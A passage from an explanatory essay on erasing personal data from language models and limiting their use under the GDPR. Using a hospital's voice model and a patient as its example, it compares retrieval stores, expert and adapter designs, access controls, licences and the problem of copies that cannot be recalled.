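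The 0.11% is encouraging, but it comes from asking questions, and Raeesi and Roed did not run a relearning test. Results for a newer design suggest that some facts do get into the weights. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, let the model search with its internal numbers instead of a written query, and tested it with and without the store. These are percentages for models with 360 million parameters trained on Wikipedia:

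| | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM with store | Co-LMLM without store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| Questions about obscure subjects (PopQA) | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| Completing factual statements (T-REx) | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |

The store greatly improves a small model. But without it, the model still completes over a quarter of the factual statements and does nearly as well as the ordinary model on obscure subjects. Some of these answers may be good guesses. Others may be facts that the marking software missed, and deleting entries from the store won't remove those facts from the model.

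For the hospital's chatbot, a store is probably the best of these designs. The hospital could use an existing language model, keep the interviews in a database and delete Anna's row when she asks. That meets (a) for her interview, provided the existing model was not trained on it. It also meets (b) if the hospital finds the other entries about her. The hospital could also record the permitted purposes for each entry and block queries for any other purpose. But a store can't replace training for the voice model, where (c) matters most, because that model has to learn a pattern from many recordings.

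### Experts and adapters

A developer can also give each dataset its own weights instead of keeping the data outside the weights. FlexOlmo (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) does this with a mixture of experts, a network in which a router sends each token to a few of several specialised parts.

The developer first trains a public model. Each data owner takes a copy, freezes all the copy's weights, and trains one new expert alongside them on its own data. The owners give the developer their experts but not their data, and the developer combines the experts into one model. To withdraw a dataset, the developer leaves out the expert trained on it and the corresponding row of the router. When the researchers left out the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed otherwise.

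A version of FlexOlmo with four datasets averaged 47.8 on a range of tests, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. A model trained on all the data together, with twice the computation, reached 51.5. Keeping the datasets separate lowered the average by about four points. The full version with eight datasets also uses 20 billion weights for each token, whereas the public model has 7 billion.

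The frozen weights can't carry traces of a withdrawn dataset, because the owner's data never changed them, but the router may. To reach the score of 47.8, the researchers tuned the router after combining the experts, on public texts chosen for their similarity to the private ones. After a withdrawal, the router's remaining rows are still adapted to the missing expert. The trace is probably slight, but a developer who wants a strict guarantee would need to repeat the tuning after each withdrawal, or skip it and lose about one point.

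FlexOlmo removes whole datasets rather than individual people's data. If the hospital contributed an expert trained on its patients' interviews, switching off that expert to withdraw Anna's interview would also withdraw those of the other 999 patients. The hospital could instead retrain its expert without her interview, leaving the other contributors' experts unchanged. Training a separate expert for each patient would make withdrawal trivial, but an expert can't learn to recognise depression from one interview. SISA's shards involve the same compromise between making withdrawal easy and having enough data to learn from.

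While the expert is in use, it can also leak its training data. Shi and colleagues gave the model the beginnings of 10,000 mathematical documents and had it try ten times to continue each one. It reproduced 0.7% of them almost exactly, compared with 0.1% for a public model never trained on them. They recommend training experts on sensitive data with differential privacy.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, GRAM, that comes closer to purpose limitation. It is meant to let one model offer different abilities to different users, so that a virologist could use the model's knowledge of viruses but the general public could not. GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module and sometimes trains the shared weights too. To withhold the subject,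 the developer leaves out the module.

The researchers compared GRAM with filtering, which meant training a separate model for each type of user on filtered data. They tested both methods on children's stories about different topics and scored each by the share of ordinary training needed to match its performance. On allowed topics, GRAM reached 95% and filtering 96%. On a forbidden topic, GRAM fell to 61% and filtering to 65%. The forbidden-topic scores are far above zero because much of predicting a story depends on ordinary English. With five types of user, GRAM needed a fifth of the computation that filtering did, and its performance stayed close to filtering's in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

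GRAM has a weakness as a method of erasure, though, because in the main experiment with real scientific texts, the shared weights learned from the sensitive material about half the time. A model can be bad at virology overall and still have memorised one patient's phone number from a virology paper, which its average performance on the subject wouldn't reveal.

Adapters avoid this problem if the developer first trains the shared model on other data and freezes it. In the same study, adapters for individual subjects did about as well as GRAM, but they interfered with each other when several were active. *AdapterSwap* proposes separate adapters for different groups of data so that a developer can remove one or restrict it to certain users, just as only some hospital employees may see patient records. The hospital could train one adapter for each clinic that supplies interviews and delete that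 adapter if the clinic withdraws.

All this assumes that the data is labelled correctly. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of it, filtered models and adapters performed at 85% on forbidden subjects, because the unlabelled texts had trained the shared weights. GRAM stayed at 60%. Its modules seem to learn from similar material even without labels. Shilov and colleagues measured the same effect when they tried to remove Spanish from a small bilingual model. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, and the shared weights learned about as much from them as an ordinary model would from 1 million. Their method slowed training by about 6%.

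Spanish and virology are easy to recognise, but facts about Anna have no common style or vocabulary that would draw them into one module. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) therefore assigns removable neurons to individual texts that occur repeatedly. The method worked much less well when copies of the same text often received different labels, as might happen if several websites carried edited versions of Anna's post. Roland and colleagues mention a 2026 method by Ghosal and others that isolates many individual facts, but it was tested at only one model size.

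Removable parts can serve (c) when the forbidden purpose needs knowledge that the permitted one doesn't. A hospital could share its speech model with a transcription service but leave out the depression adapter. But the insurer and the clinic want the same ability, so no division of the weights can help one and exclude the other. Roland and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for overlapping abilities.

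### Controlling who uses the model

The hospital can still choose hosted access by keeping the voice model on its own servers. It could give accounts only to clinics, block any account that suddenly submits thousands of short telephone calls, and log every query so that an authority can check what the model is used for. This design addresses (c) more directly than any of the others, but it doesn't affect (a).

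A clinic with an account could pass the scores to an insurer. An insurer with enough scored recordings could also train its own model to imitate the hospital's by distillation, which developers use to make smaller models. The hospital can make this harder by limiting queries or by returning "refer to a specialist" instead of an exact score, but clinicians would then get less information too.

Contracts and licences are needed where technical controls end. The hospital could require clinics to use scores only for treatment, keep records and allow inspections. If it published the weights, it could attach a licence that prohibits insurance pricing and obliges anyone who passes the model on to impose the same terms. How well this works depends on whether the hospital would notice a breach and sue. Anna normally couldn't sue, because she isn't a party to the contract. And if the hospital itself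 wants to sell to the insurer, it can write a different contract, whereas purpose limitation for models would forbid the sale.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Erasing Anna's data from a model on the hospital's own servers is a single operation. It becomes much harder once other people hold copies of the model or have built later versions of it, the "models in the dark" mentioned earlier. Graßhoff and colleagues distinguish three situations.

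If the hospital offers the model only as a service, it has just one copy to update. If it has given the weights to known recipients, it has to notify them under Article 19 of the GDPR. Anna can also ask who they are so that she can write to them. This is manageable with a handful of clinics, although each update may be many gigabytes.

If the hospital has published the weights, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps, considering the available technology and the cost, to inform other controllers that Anna wants them to erase any copies of her data. The hospital doesn't have to make sure that they comply. For a popular model, even informing everyone is close to impossible. Meta's Llama models have been downloaded more than a billion times, and although that includes repeated downloads by the same people, Meta can hardly know who all of them are. The GDPR also has no equivalent duty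 for corrections, so if the published model generates the false claim that Anna has schizophrenia, the hospital need not tell the public that it has fixed the mistake.

Graßhoff and colleagues suggest that published models could come with an update mechanism, as other software does. People who run the weights on their own computers could switch it off, and an update wouldn't repair models already derived from the old version. For example, the model with a single weight averaged the records 10 and 2 to get 6. Suppose a company merged it with its own model by averaging that weight with its own, 12, to get 9. If the hospital then removes the first record and publishes the corrected weight, 2, the company's model stays at 9 until the company repeats the merger and gets 7. If the company had fine-tuned the old model instead, it would have to repeat the fine-tuning.

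After several such steps, it may be unclear whether a model still contains anything from the original. Graßhoff and colleagues note that models can pass back and forth between companies. If Anna writes to a company in the middle of the chain, it may erase her data properly while the models before and after its own still contain her data.

The designs differ in how well they work once someone copies the model. Filtering protects Anna in every copy, because nobody can extract from the weights what never influenced them. Differential privacy also protects her in every copy, because the same bound applies to any model derived from the weights alone. But both are fixed at training, and neither limits the purposes a user can choose. Stores, experts and adapters let a developer change its mind later, and access controls let it refuse a purpose, but only while it controls the relevant part. For example,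 anyone who has downloaded FlexOlmo with its news expert can leave the expert switched on.

A hospital that wants to publish something useful without losing this control could release a speech model trained on public recordings and keep the depression adapter on its own servers. Other researchers could build on the speech model, and the hospital could still retrain the adapter without Anna's data or deny the insurer access to the adapter.
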